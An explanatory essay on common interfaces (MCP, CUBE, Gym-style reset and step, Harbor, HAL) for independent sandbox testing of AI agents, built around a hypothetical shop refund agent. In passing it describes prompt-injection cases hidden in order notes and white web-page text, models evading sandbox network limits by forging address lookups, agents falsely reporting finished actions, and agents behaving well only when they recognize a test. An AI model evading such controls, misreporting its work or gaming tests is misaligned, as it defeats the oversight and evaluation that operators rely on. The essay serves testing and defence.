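# Standardized agent interfaces and independent sandbox testing of AI agents

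## The claim and its premises

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as querying a database, filling in a web form or sending a message. An agent that misreads a request may pay the wrong person or delete the wrong file. Developers test their agents for such failures, and governments have begun to do so too. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran together, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* covers a smaller project, in which the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested agents on customer-service and office tasks. Bodies like these can act as independent testers, meaning they neither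 built the agent nor answer to its developers.

Most developers connect their agents to tools, browsers, terminals and desktops in their own way, so a test that an independent tester builds for one agent often does not fit another. The usual proposed remedy is a common interface, an agreed form for the actions an agent sends out and the observations it gets back. One prominent candidate is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools. NIST, the US standards agency, warns of a "fragmented ecosystem" if agents cannot work with one another and with outside systems. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, go further and call a unified framework necessary, one that would fix prompts, memory and scoring as well as tools. The narrower claim examined here is that common interfaces are a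 precondition for outsiders to test agents in environments the outsiders control.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop puts an agent on its customer-service page and gives it three tools: `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. A customer writes that order 4471, a $38 teapot, arrived with a cracked lid, and asks for a refund.

The shop's scaffold, the software around the model that builds its prompts and runs its loop, sends the model this message along with the refund policy and a description of each tool. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run `look_up_order` on order 4471. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own". The shop's code reads the request and queries the order database, and the scaffold returns the result to the model, which shows a $38 order delivered on Tuesday and not yet refunded. OpenAI's developer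 guide *Function calling* describes the same cycle of request, tool call, execution and second request. In this run, the scaffold calls the model four times. The first three responses are tool calls to look up the order, refund $38 and send a confirmation email, and the fourth is a closing reply to the customer. The ordered record of all these steps is the run's trajectory.

The order database, the payment service, the mail server and the customer make up the agent's environment. The agent is the model and the scaffold working together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of both. A rival shop that runs the same model with a looser refund policy in its prompt is running a different agent.

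A tester can step in wherever one part of the system passes something to another. Chawla and Koul (2026) describe *Chronicle*, a system for recording and replaying agent runs. They use "boundary" for model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, where a second run may depart from the first. Two other places matter to a tester, one on the customer's side and one behind the tools.

| Boundary | What passes in the refund case | What a tester could do there |
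|---|---|---|
| Customer messages | The complaint and the agent's replies | Write the complaint, or have a second model play the customer |
| Model call | Prompt and history go out; text or a tool call comes back | Record the reply, serve an old one, or swap the model |
| Routing decision | The scaffold's choice to continue, stop or fetch a human | Record the choice or force the other branch |
| Tool call | A request to refund $38 on order 4471, then a confirmation | Return an invented order, an error or a hostile note |
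| Service traffic | The tool code's own request to the payment provider | Put a fake payment service in the provider's place |

The form of the boundary depends on the agent. If the shop's agent used the staff's order screen instead of calling tools, it would receive screenshots and send clicks and keystrokes. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate desktops, uses this kind of boundary. It runs the agent in one sandbox and the desktop in another, and the same agent implementation can run across several benchmarks.

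### What a test of it involves

Chawla and Koul recorded an incident in which the refund was equal to the order number. In the teapot case, this mistake would make the shop pay out $4,471. A tester can check whether the agent makes it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the tester can reset and whose effects do not reach the outside world. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, add that a sandbox needs ways to monitor, intervene and keep evidence. They distinguish it from a benchmark, which fixes tasks and a metric for comparison, and from a simulator, which only models a world.

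The evaluation harness loads the invented order, submits the complaint, records the run and passes the result to a verifier, the program or judge that decides whether the agent completed the task. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the task description, the tool interfaces and the starting state of the environment as parts of the test's input. If the test tells the agent about a teapot but leaves order 4471 out of the database, the test itself is faulty.

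The verifier should check the environment rather than rely on the agent's account. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test combines several checks: the refund went through, the ticket is closed, the agent verified the customer's identity, the amount was at most $100, the conversation took no more than ten turns, and a second model found the tone sympathetic. A single run is weak evidence because a model's outputs vary. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The tester therefore repeats the test, and has to reset order 4471 to unrefunded before each attempt.

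### Replay, simulation and live testing

In replay, some of the responses come from an earlier trajectory. Suppose the shop rewrites its refund policy and the tester runs the revised agent against last week's recording. When the agent looks up order 4471, it receives last week's answer. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests. If it transposes two digits and looks up order 4417, the recording contains no response. Chawla and Koul distinguish full replay, in which every boundary returns its recorded output and no model runs, from cut-point replay, in which chosen boundaries run live. With a cut-point, the tester could keep the model's recorded request for $4,471 and see whether a new version of `issue_refund` blocks it.

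A simulation computes a new response to each action the agent takes. If the agent looks up order 4417, it gets another customer's order for a kettle, and if it tries to refund order 4471 a second time, it gets an error. The simulation can be ordinary code or another language model. Seah and colleagues wrote their tools by hand because they wanted to compare agents consistently across languages. Some of the test sets they borrowed had used a language model to emulate the tools, which made the tools flexible but caused their outputs to vary from run to run.

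Live testing uses the real shop. The tester buys a teapot, complains about it and waits for the refund. Every response is real, including the delays and untidy data, but the tester cannot reset the shop's records, control the payment provider's responses or safely try anything hostile. Singh and colleagues note that even supervised field trials carry direct harm and privacy risks.

### Four premises

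The case for common interfaces as a precondition can be set out in four steps.

1. An outside tester must be able to face the agent with an environment whose responses the tester controls.
2. That control needs a boundary where the tester can intercept calls.
3. Without boundaries shared across agents, every pair of agent and environment needs its own connection, which outsiders cannot afford.
4. What the agent does at that boundary predicts what it does in real use.

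Premise 1 rests on the need to test agents against events that are too rare to wait for. A shop may go months without a customer who hides an instruction in an order note telling the agent to refund everything on the account. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for grading released agents, asks for at least twenty cases of such injected instructions, none of which the developer has seen, and at least ten tool errors, time-outs and malformed outputs, with five or more repetitions of every scenario. It is hard to see how anyone could produce these on demand without controlling what the tools return. But the scheme also gives credit for weaker evidence, including the developer's own runs and a published suite that anyone can re-run, and perhaps outsiders could learn enough from those. Naik and colleagues graded 30 public agents from code and documentation alone and capped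 each at two of seven stripes, but that cap is a rule of the scheme and is little evidence of what a careful reader of code would miss. The premise would gain support from faults that turn up only in a sandbox the outsider controls, and would fail if audits of code and logs caught the same faults as sandbox tests.

Premise 2 seems to hold for the refund agent, because its three tools all run in the shop's own code. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use on its platform works this way. But some tools, such as web search, page fetching and code execution, run on the model provider's servers, and the application usually sees their results only after the fact. If the shop's agent used built-in search to read a courier's delivery notices, a tester at the shop's tool boundary could not insert a false notice. The tester may be able to get around this by publishing a web page for the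 agent to find, or by placing a real order with an awkward history. The relevant evidence is therefore whether testers have gained the control they needed by setting up an agent's surroundings in this way, without intercepting any calls.

Premise 3 makes one point about engineering and another about budgets. The engineering point can be seen in ICLR Blogposts' *Ready For General Agents?*, which compares benchmarks where agents talk to a customer, click in a browser or type commands in a terminal. The refund agent fits only the conversational kind, and a web-browsing agent has no way to talk to the customer. Seah and colleagues met the same mismatch when they borrowed 18 fraud tasks that required work on websites, and they had to redesign the tools. *CUBE* (2026) proposes a universal interface between benchmarks and evaluation frameworks to reduce this custom work.

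Whether outsiders can afford the work is a separate question, and the premise would be weaker if adapters were cheap to build, including by having coding agents write them. Testers can also avoid the pairs altogether. For the fraud and leakage tests in the joint exercise, the teams built one simple scaffold and put two models into it. This meant testing the models inside the testers' own software, so a shop whose agent has its own prompt and its own refund checks would learn rather little from the result.

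Any conclusion about real customers depends on premise 4. Singh and colleagues give such conclusions a fixed form: in a given sandbox, a system showed property *P* over the scenarios that were run, and this supports a claim *D* about deployment only as far as the stated assumptions justify it. For the shop, *P* might be that the agent never refunded more than the purchase price in 500 simulated complaints, and *D* that it will not overpay next month. Going from *P* to *D* requires assumptions about how faithful the sandbox's responses were, how many kinds of complaint the scenarios covered and whether behaviour carries over to the shop. Singh and colleagues hold that the claim is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. They also distinguish repeatability from transfer, so a sandbox that gives the same result a thousand times may still predict the agent's behaviour in the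 shop poorly.

This is in tension with the demand for control. Zhu and colleagues want sandboxes with fixed, versioned copies of live systems, and they concede that such sandboxes resemble real conditions less. Seah and colleagues say much the same of their synthetic tools, which they chose to avoid harm outside the test. The most direct evidence would come from comparing how one release of an agent behaves in the sandbox and with customers. The premise gains support if the agent overpays about as often in both, but a finding that it behaves well only when it recognizes a test would count against it.

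### Three readings of "precondition"

On the strictest reading, common interfaces are necessary, so without them no outsider can test an agent in an environment the outsider controls. One good counterexample would refute this, if it showed a tester outside the developer's control connecting to a deployed agent through a private interface. The joint exercise does not qualify, since the testers supplied the scaffold and picked models with built-in tool calling. The word "afford" in premise 3 is also a problem for the strict reading, because expense stops only some testers. A defender would need to show that even a rich tester would fail, or one to whom the developer hands a finished connection. ICLR Blogposts cautions against settling on one protocol early, partly because evaluators may want to test the protocol itself, and proposes a layer above the protocols that would let each agent keep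 its native interface. If that layer works, only the testers' description of tasks and actions has to be common.

Others may read the claim as saying that a shared interface is sufficient for outsiders to test agents. It would be supported if outsiders tested a wide range of agents with nothing from the developers beyond the shared interface. A single agent that uses MCP throughout but that outsiders still cannot test would count against it. For example, the shop might refuse access, or nobody might have written a verifier for refunds. Zhu and colleagues favour standardization but argue that protocols such as MCP are not sufficient, because they specify the syntax of tool calls but not how to judge what the agent did.

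On the most modest reading, common interfaces lower the cost of outside testing, so more of it happens. The relevant evidence is how many hours or lines of code it takes to connect an agent to an environment with and without the shared interface, and whether the agent's scores stay the same after the move. Testers take the problem seriously. According to NIST's account of an earlier government pilot, participants ran the model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to start a discussion about making such toolkits work together. Even this modest reading would be weaker if connection turned out to be a small part of the total cost. Teams in the joint exercise also had to translate tasks and tools into eight languages and pay people to annotate the trajectories, and a common interface would not have removed either expense.

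## What common interfaces for agents fix and what they leave open

The refund agent's developers could adopt a common interface between the scaffold and the tools, between the agent and a web page, or between the whole agent and the sandbox around it. Each interface fixes the form of certain messages. It doesn't determine how the order database or the payment service behaves when a message arrives, so a tester has to get both the form and the behavior right.

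### A refund over MCP

So far the shop's own code has run the three tools. Suppose the shop moves them to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to any agent that can connect. The scaffold then needs an MCP client to communicate with the server. The client and server exchange messages in JSON, a text format for structured data, and each request has an ID so that the client can match the response to it.

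The client begins with a `tools/list` request. The server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each tool, the schema being a list of the tool's arguments and their types. The entry for refunds might read:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer's order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
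      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The scaffold passes this definition to the model in whichever format the model's provider expects. When the model asks for the refund, the client sends a `tools/call` request, shown here without its metadata:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 38}}}
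```

The server runs the tool and answers under the same ID:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Refund accepted"}],
            "isError": false}}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also covers calls that do not go through. A request for a tool that does not exist returns a protocol error, which the scaffold may or may not pass on to the model. The schema alone would allow a refund of $4,471, because 4471 is a valid number. If the shop's code rejects the refund because it exceeds the purchase price, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, which the scaffold should show to the model so that it can try again. The server can also request more input, such as a manager's approval, and the client then repeats the call with the approval attached. A tester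 who controls the server can produce any of these responses on demand and observe whether the agent corrects the amount or tells the customer that the money is on its way.

These messages follow the current version, dated 2026-07-28. In earlier versions, the client opened with a handshake and, over HTTP, might then have to include a session ID in every request. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) explain in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that each request is now self-contained. A server that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier, called a handle, that the model passes back as an argument.

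This change helps testers because state that used to sit in the connection now appears in the calls, where they can record it. Every HTTP request also carries the tool's name in a header, so a tester could put a gateway in front of the server to send `issue_refund` calls to a fake server and let `look_up_order` calls through. The fake can use the real server's name, which is self-reported and unverified according to the Model Context Protocol's Python documentation. But the model now has to copy each handle correctly from one call to the next, which adds a possible source of error.

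Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and moved it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets a schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on March 30, 2027. Core Maintainers help decide which proposals go in, and proposals that are not ready wait for a later release. Deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months. An outside tester can therefore plan for changes, but has to maintain its connection to MCP as well as build it.

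The main MCP software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. This figure indicates interest more than testability, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and the count does not show how many deployed agents send their consequential actions through MCP.

A different protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers messages between agents, so one agent can hand a task to another. The test platform AgentBeats uses it to give tasks to the agent under test. If the shop's agent accepted A2A requests, an outsider could send it the complaint about the teapot and read the reply without knowing anything about its scaffold. But the tester would have only a customer's access, and the agent would still look up order 4471 in the shop's own database.

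### Two refund services with one schema

Suppose two payment companies, Alder and Birch, both offer `issue_refund` with exactly the schema above, and both answer "Refund accepted". The shop can switch between them without changing its agent, but the services differ in ways that matter to a customer with a broken teapot.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Remembers each refund and rejects a second one on the same order | Treats every call as a new refund |
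| Time | Moves the money before it answers | Answers at once and moves the money overnight |
| Side effects | None beyond the payment | Also emails the customer and puts the teapot back in stock |
| Errors | Times out only when no money has moved | Can time out after it has accepted the refund |
| Permissions | Refuses refunds above $100 from an agent's account | Accepts any amount the shop's balance covers |
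| Reset | Has a test mode that restores the order | Cannot undo a refund |

If the connection times out just after the agent requests the $38 refund, many agents would try again. Alder has moved no money at that point, so the second request produces the only payment. But Birch may already have accepted the first request, in which case it pays $76 for a $38 teapot. An agent could handle 500 simulated complaints against Alder without overpaying and then pay double the first time Birch times out. Birch's overnight delay can also lead to a double refund, because an agent that checks the payment record right after a refund finds nothing there and may issue another.

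MCP partly addresses this with four optional hints. A server can use them to indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed system. The protocol treats a tool without hints as the riskiest kind on all four, so a careful scaffold would not repeat a refund on Birch automatically. According to a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026), many servers ship without hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A server can also mislabel its tools, and the post recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever someone needs a guarantee. None of the four hints covers delay, refund limits or reset. Birch could mention its overnight delay in the tool's description, but the protocol cannot check that the description is true.

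The list of tools can differ as well. MCP lets a server vary the list with the caller's authorization, so a tester using a test account may see fewer tools than the deployed agent does. This can change the result even if every tool on the shorter list works identically. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and specialist agents in stages, then repeats tasks from earlier stages. Some agents failed tasks they had previously solved, although their models had not changed. The measure of retained performance fell by as much as 34.7%, with the largest drop occurring when specialist agents were added.

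In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) treats stateful environments as one of two main engineering bottlenecks. The difficulties he lists include tool validity, keeping state isolated between runs and handling the passage of time, which largely match the rows of the table above. A shared schema spares the tester from writing a new connection for Birch, but someone still has to find out that Birch pays twice and build a stand-in that does the same.

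### Reset and step

MCP has no general command for restoring an earlier state, such as order 4471 before its refund. Interfaces for starting over come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and needs a fresh start for each attempt. The Arcade Learning Environment, from the early 2010s, gave researchers a common way to connect learning programs to dozens of Atari games. The program received the screen image, chose a joystick movement and then received the change in score. It could also restart the game at any time.

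OpenAI's Gym extended the pattern in 2016 to many other kinds of environment, using two functions. `reset` puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. In a refund test, `reset` would load the unrefunded order, and each `step` would carry out one tool call. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, is still the standard against which other interfaces are compared. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make long sequences of decisions, criticizes the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 for using its own software kit instead of Gymnasium.

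OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, offers the same pattern over HTTP, with `reset`, `step` and a third function, `state`. It packages environments as Docker containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and has an MCP interface for tool calls. *CUBE* counted more than 30 OpenEnv environments in March 2026. It also noted that if several tasks share a service, such as one web shop used by the whole benchmark, users have to set up that service themselves.

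Gym's pattern suits environments that wait for the agent to act. Atari games fit if the emulator pauses between actions, but a working computer keeps running. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) puts visual puzzles, mazes and terminal tasks behind a single interface, in which the agent submits actions as JSON and receives observations as files. In the puzzles, nothing happens until the agent acts. In the terminal tasks, programs the agent has started can keep running while it decides what to do next, so an agent that repeats the same sequence of actions may find the computer in a different state. Thinking time therefore matters in the terminal tasks but not in the puzzles, even though both use the same interface and a recording of the messages would look much the same.

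### CUBE

CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments) combines MCP's approach to actions with Gym's approach to resetting and scoring. The idea is that an author wraps a benchmark once, and any evaluation or training platform that supports the standard can then run it.

The two are combined because a `step` function normally blocks, meaning it returns only when the action has finished. Suppose the refund agent wants the courier's delivery record, which takes 30 seconds, the payment history, which takes two, and the customer's past messages, which take five. With a blocking step, it waits 37 seconds. If it can send the requests together, it waits 30 and can start reading the payment history after two. A blocking step also holds up new messages, so if the customer writes "never mind, I found the lid" during the wait, the agent won't see it until the courier has answered. *CUBE* names two benchmarks,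 ARE and GAIA-2, that require agents to manage several slow operations at once. MCP allows simultaneous requests because the IDs match each answer to its request, whatever order the answers arrive in.

The standard has four layers. The task layer covers a single attempt, and the benchmark layer covers finding tasks, starting them and running the services they share. The methods of these two layers follow, with a refund test as the example.

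| Layer | Method | Caller | In a refund test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | `tools/list`, `tools/call` | Agent | Find the three tools and use them |
| Task | `resources/list`, `resources/read` | Agent | Read the complaint and the refund policy |
| Task | `cube/step` | Agent | Issue the refund and get a score in the same reply, as in Gym |
| Task | `cube/reset` | Harness | Set order 4471 back to unrefunded |
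| Task | `cube/evaluate` | Harness | Score the state of the payment record |
| Task | `cube/privileged_info` | Harness | Give a judge the correct amount |
| Task | `cube/close` | Harness | Clean up after the attempt |
| Benchmark | `cube/info`, `cube/tasks` | Harness | Read what the benchmark needs and list its complaints |
| Benchmark | `cube/spawn` | Harness | Start the teapot complaint and return its address |
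| Benchmark | `cube/status`, `cube/shutdown` | Harness | Check on running complaints and stop them |

A tester has to prevent the agent from accessing the harness's methods, because the privileged information those methods expose may include the right answer or the verifier's source code.

In the package layer, the benchmark's author declares what the benchmark needs, such as a container or a virtual machine, and the person running it chooses where to get it. Moving from a laptop to a cloud provider should then take one configuration change. The registry layer is a public index that lists each benchmark's licence, hardware needs, number of tasks and download location.

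CUBE also requires every package to include a few debug tasks and a debug agent, which is a fixed script that solves them. For the teapot, the script would look up order 4471, refund $38 and send the email. The run must end with a reward of exactly 1.0. If it does not, the environment or the verifier is at fault, since no language model took part. This check would catch a benchmark whose author forgot to put the order in the database, but it would miss a verifier that also gives 1.0 for a refund of $4,471. To catch that, a tester would want a second script that overpays on purpose and has to fail.

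The stress tests run many tasks at once under limited resources. They check that resetting twice has the same effect as resetting once, that simultaneous tasks stay separate, and that the benchmark uses no more memory and disk than its author declared. If two attempts at a refund test shared a database, the first agent's refund would make the second agent's order look already refunded.

A benchmark can be listed in the registry without having passed all this. According to AI Alliance's *CUBE Registry*, three checks can block a submission: one on ownership, one on installation and interfaces, and a review by a language model. An automated job also tries a debug task, but failing it does not block the listing, because most real benchmarks need more than the free test machine provides. The full stress run happens in the cloud after the benchmark is listed, and a benchmark that fails it stays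 in the index with the label "degraded".

Adoption has been slow. *CUBE* reported nine wrapped benchmarks in March 2026 and aimed for a critical mass by the end of the year. By June the AI Alliance, which hosts the project, counted ten out of 307 published agent benchmarks and said connections to the major evaluation and training platforms were still in development. AI Alliance's *CUBE Standard* labelled the software alpha and warned that its interfaces might change, a fair reason for benchmark authors to wait.

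Meanwhile, other teams kept making their own formats. *UniACE* (May 2026) describes each benchmark as a set of instructions, tools and an environment, and runs it with a fixed scaffold. *CUA-Lite* (October 2026) combines 12 benchmarks for desktops, browsers and phones, and leaves most of them on their own runtimes. So a team that wanted many benchmarks in one place could get them without waiting for a universal standard. That counts against the strict reading of "precondition", at least for connecting benchmarks to one another. Connecting them to somebody else's deployed agent is harder, and CUBE helps less with that because it standardizes the benchmark's side of the connection.

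### The sandbox itself

The environment needs a machine to run on, and sandbox providers have their own commands for creating and deleting one. OpenSandbox, which joined the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026, is an attempt at a common set of commands. The foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) divides OpenSandbox into two interfaces. The lifecycle interface creates, pauses, resumes, copies and deletes sandboxes. The execution interface uses a small program inside each sandbox to run commands, handle files and measure processor and memory use.

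The same requests work whether the sandbox runs on Docker, which manages containers on one machine, or on Kubernetes, which spreads them over many. The tester of the refund agent could build the fake order database on a laptop and later run a thousand complaints on a cluster with little rewriting. A snapshot would preserve the clean starting state, but restoring it would not undo changes outside the sandbox. If the test used a real payment provider's trial account, the provider would still have a record of the refund.

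A common set of commands also doesn't determine how well the sandbox isolates the agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, tested its own sandbox software, SPACE, with nine frontier models. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Isolating, Automating, Observing, and Evaluating Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that no model broke out of its virtual machine, but four got around the network restrictions, in 11 of 54 runs. They forged address lookups and exploited internet addresses shared by permitted and forbidden sites. Perplexity has since closed the gap. Two sandboxes could accept the same list of permitted sites through the same interface, but only one might enforce it against a capable agent. In a test with hostile instructions, that difference determines whether a mistake stays inside the sandbox.

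### Three views of a web page

Some agents have no tools built by the shop and use its web pages instead. Suppose an agent is using the staff's order page, and order 4471 has already been refunded, so the refund button is grey. A browser can present that button to the agent in three ways.

| Observation | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Page code | `<button id="rf-4471" class="btn sm" disabled>Refund</button>`, among thousands of other lines |
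| Accessibility tree | `button "Refund", disabled`, in an outline that browsers prepare for screen readers |
| Screenshot | A grey rectangle with the word "Refund" on it, near the right edge |

The page code is the most complete and usually the longest. It can include things staff would not see, such as a hidden field or white text on a white background. The accessibility tree is much shorter, but its quality depends on the site's developers. If they made the refund button an unlabelled icon, the tree may contain only `button`. Only a screenshot shows the agent the customer's photo of the cracked lid. It also works on any site, but the agent must read small print and click in the right place, and the screenshot leaves out anything below the edge of the window.

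Whether an agent reads page code or looks at screenshots changes what a test measures. An instruction hidden in white text reaches an agent that reads the code but may never reach one that looks at screenshots. A tester who uses a different view from the deployed agent's could therefore report a weakness that the deployed agent does not have, or miss one that it does.

BrowserGym gives web agents a common, Gym-like environment. It brings several web benchmarks under one set of observations and actions and can supply all three views, but it leaves open which of them the agent uses. WebArena, a benchmark made up of working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, also lets the agent's designer choose the browser tools. CUBE therefore requires a default set of tools, which researchers can replace. Other benchmarks narrow the choice of views through their tasks. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) trains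 and tests agents on a benchmark whose 910 tasks require images as well as page text.

WebMCP, an experimental addition to browsers, would let agents call tools that a page provides instead of reading the page. The order page, for example, could provide an `issue_refund` tool alongside its refund button. Microsoft's browser-testing program Playwright can already list and call these tools, according to the Daily AI in Testing Briefing. This gives testers a clearly defined interface within the page, but only on sites whose owners have written the tools. Owners also have to keep the tool and the button consistent. If the page disables the button after a refund but the tool still accepts calls, an agent could refund the same order twice, which staff using the button could not do.

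### The terminal and the screen

Terminals and graphical interfaces were common long before anyone tried to standardize agents. A terminal takes typed commands and returns text, while a graphical interface shows an image on a screen and takes mouse and keyboard input. Benchmark builders have been able to use both without asking agent developers to agree on anything new.

The terminal can serve as a common interface for agents from competing companies. Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of 70 research tasks that scientists drew from their own work, and Terminal-Bench lists results for three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok Build. The best result, from Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, was 30% of tasks solved. The models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 also ran inside Claude Code, so a model can run in another company's scaffold.

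Testers here have a good deal of control without intercepting tool calls. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes each task in current benchmarks as a container with a whole project in it, sometimes including several running applications. The tester decides what is in the container and then runs the agent there. If the refund agent worked from a terminal, the tester could install a fake `refund` command that behaved like Birch. This is evidence against premise 2 in its literal form, since controlling the surroundings is enough for such agents. But actions are harder to recognize. A single command might look up an order, refund it and delete a log file, so a verifier has to inspect the files and services afterwards to determine what happened.

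The screen is an even more general interface, since an agent that can use a desktop can in principle use any program on it. It also takes a lot of memory, which *CUBE* puts at 20 gigabytes or more per agent for the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Even a simple click depends on shared conventions, such as the size of the screenshot, the scale of the coordinates and how long to wait before the next screenshot. *cua-speedrun* separates four things that a fair comparison has to control: the agent, the benchmark, the infrastructure and the loop that connects the model to the infrastructure. If a new model comes with a loop written for one benchmark, a change in score could come from the model or the loop.

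OpenAI tried using the screen as a universal interface in Universe, a platform it released in December 2016. Universe connected agents to more than a thousand environments, including games, browser tasks and other programs, through a remote desktop. The agent received pixels and sent back key presses and mouse movements, so nobody had to alter the programs or obtain their source code. But the programs ran in real time, so a slow agent fell behind, and agents of that period had to learn each task almost from nothing by trial and error. OpenAI later abandoned Universe and directed users to Gym Retro, a narrower project that ran old console games in emulators. MiniWoB++, an extended version of Universe's small web tasks, is still used as one of the 12 benchmarks in *CUA-Lite*.

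Universe offered a common interface a decade ago, but it lacked agents that could use it. That obstacle is largely gone, and an outsider can now put a desktop or coding agent into their own environment without a new protocol. The refund agent in its original form can't be tested this way because it has no shell or mouse, only three private tools. Someone has to write the code that connects it to Birch before anyone can test it against Birch.

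## Benchmark harnesses and the cost of connecting agents to tests

Premise 3 is that without shared boundaries, every pair of agent and environment needs its own connection. For a benchmark, this connection is code that passes the tasks to the agent, sends the agent's tool calls to the test environment and sends the result to the verifier. Connecting *m* benchmarks to *n* agents then takes *m* × *n* such connections.

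With a shared format, each benchmark and each agent needs only one adapter, and any adapted agent can run on any adapted benchmark. The number of adapters is therefore the number of agents plus the number of benchmarks, rather than one connection for every pair. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* for Harbor, an evaluation harness that began as the software behind Terminal-Bench. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Counting only 80 benchmarks, connecting every pair separately would take 1,760 connections, compared with 102 adapters. Adding a 23rd agent would take one new adapter instead of 80 new connections.

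The saving is much smaller for a small project. The difference between *m* × *n* and *m* + *n* equals (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) − 1, which is negative when there is only one agent. A tester with one agent and five benchmarks would write five direct connections, or six adapters. A shared format saves that tester work only if other people have already adapted the benchmarks, so that the tester needs to write just one adapter. For most outsiders, then, the benefit of a shared format is that they can reuse work they could not pay for themselves.

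### HAL and its single function

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a harness called HAL that connects to an agent through one Python function. The function receives tasks and returns the agent's answers, labelled by task. A wrapper for the refund agent could be this short:

```python
def run(input, **kwargs):
    return {task_id: refund_agent(task)
            for task_id, task in input.items()}
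```

HAL does the rest. It sets up an environment for the agent on the tester's own computer, in a Docker container or on a rented virtual machine, and copies in the files. It also enforces time limits, logs every model call with its cost, and scores the answers.

Kapoor and colleagues used HAL for 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had scores for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

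They estimate that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before HAL and now takes hours. They also cut the time to run an evaluation from weeks to hours, but they did this by spreading the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, which a tester who connected agents by hand could also rent. At a person-week each, the nine benchmarks would have taken about nine weeks to set up, and a researcher's pay for nine weeks is of the same order as the $40,000. So connection was a substantial part of the total cost here, which favors the modest reading of "precondition". Connection makes up a smaller share of the cost in larger evaluations. For example, Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing for one large comparison.

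The `run` function fixes only the agent's input and output. Whoever writes the wrapper decides the rest, and still has to connect the refund agent's three tools to the benchmark's order database. HAL's own evaluations involved a good deal of this pairwise work, and eight of the ten scaffolds ran on only one benchmark. The evaluations covered 13 of the 90 possible combinations of scaffold and benchmark, fewer than the 19 adapters that *m* + *n* would predict. Most of the multiplication HAL avoided was between scaffolds and models, because the LiteLLM library let one scaffold call models from many providers.

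### A Harbor task

Harbor standardizes more of the benchmark side. Every task consists of an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution, and Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* gives each a fixed place in a folder.

| File | Contents in a refund test |
|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | The complaint about order 4471 and the refund policy |
| `environment/Dockerfile` | A recipe for a container with the order database and a fake `refund` command |
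| `tests/test.sh` | A script that checks the payment record and writes a score from 0 to 1 |
| `solution/solve.sh` | A script that refunds $38 on order 4471 |

A settings file sets time limits and computing resources. Harbor builds the container, starts the agent in it with the instruction, then runs the tests and reads the score. Each task includes a solution to show that it can be completed. Before accepting a benchmark, Harbor's team runs the solutions in place of an agent and expects full marks on every task, much as CUBE does with its scripted debug agent.

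This works smoothly for agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which anyone can download and which can already use a terminal. The shop's refund agent has no terminal. Harbor can accommodate unusual agents, and for MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on medical records, contributors added one that works by sending web requests. But the refund agent would be a 23rd agent, and its code is private, so only someone with access to that code could write its adapter.

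### Inspect, the Task Standard and AgentBeats

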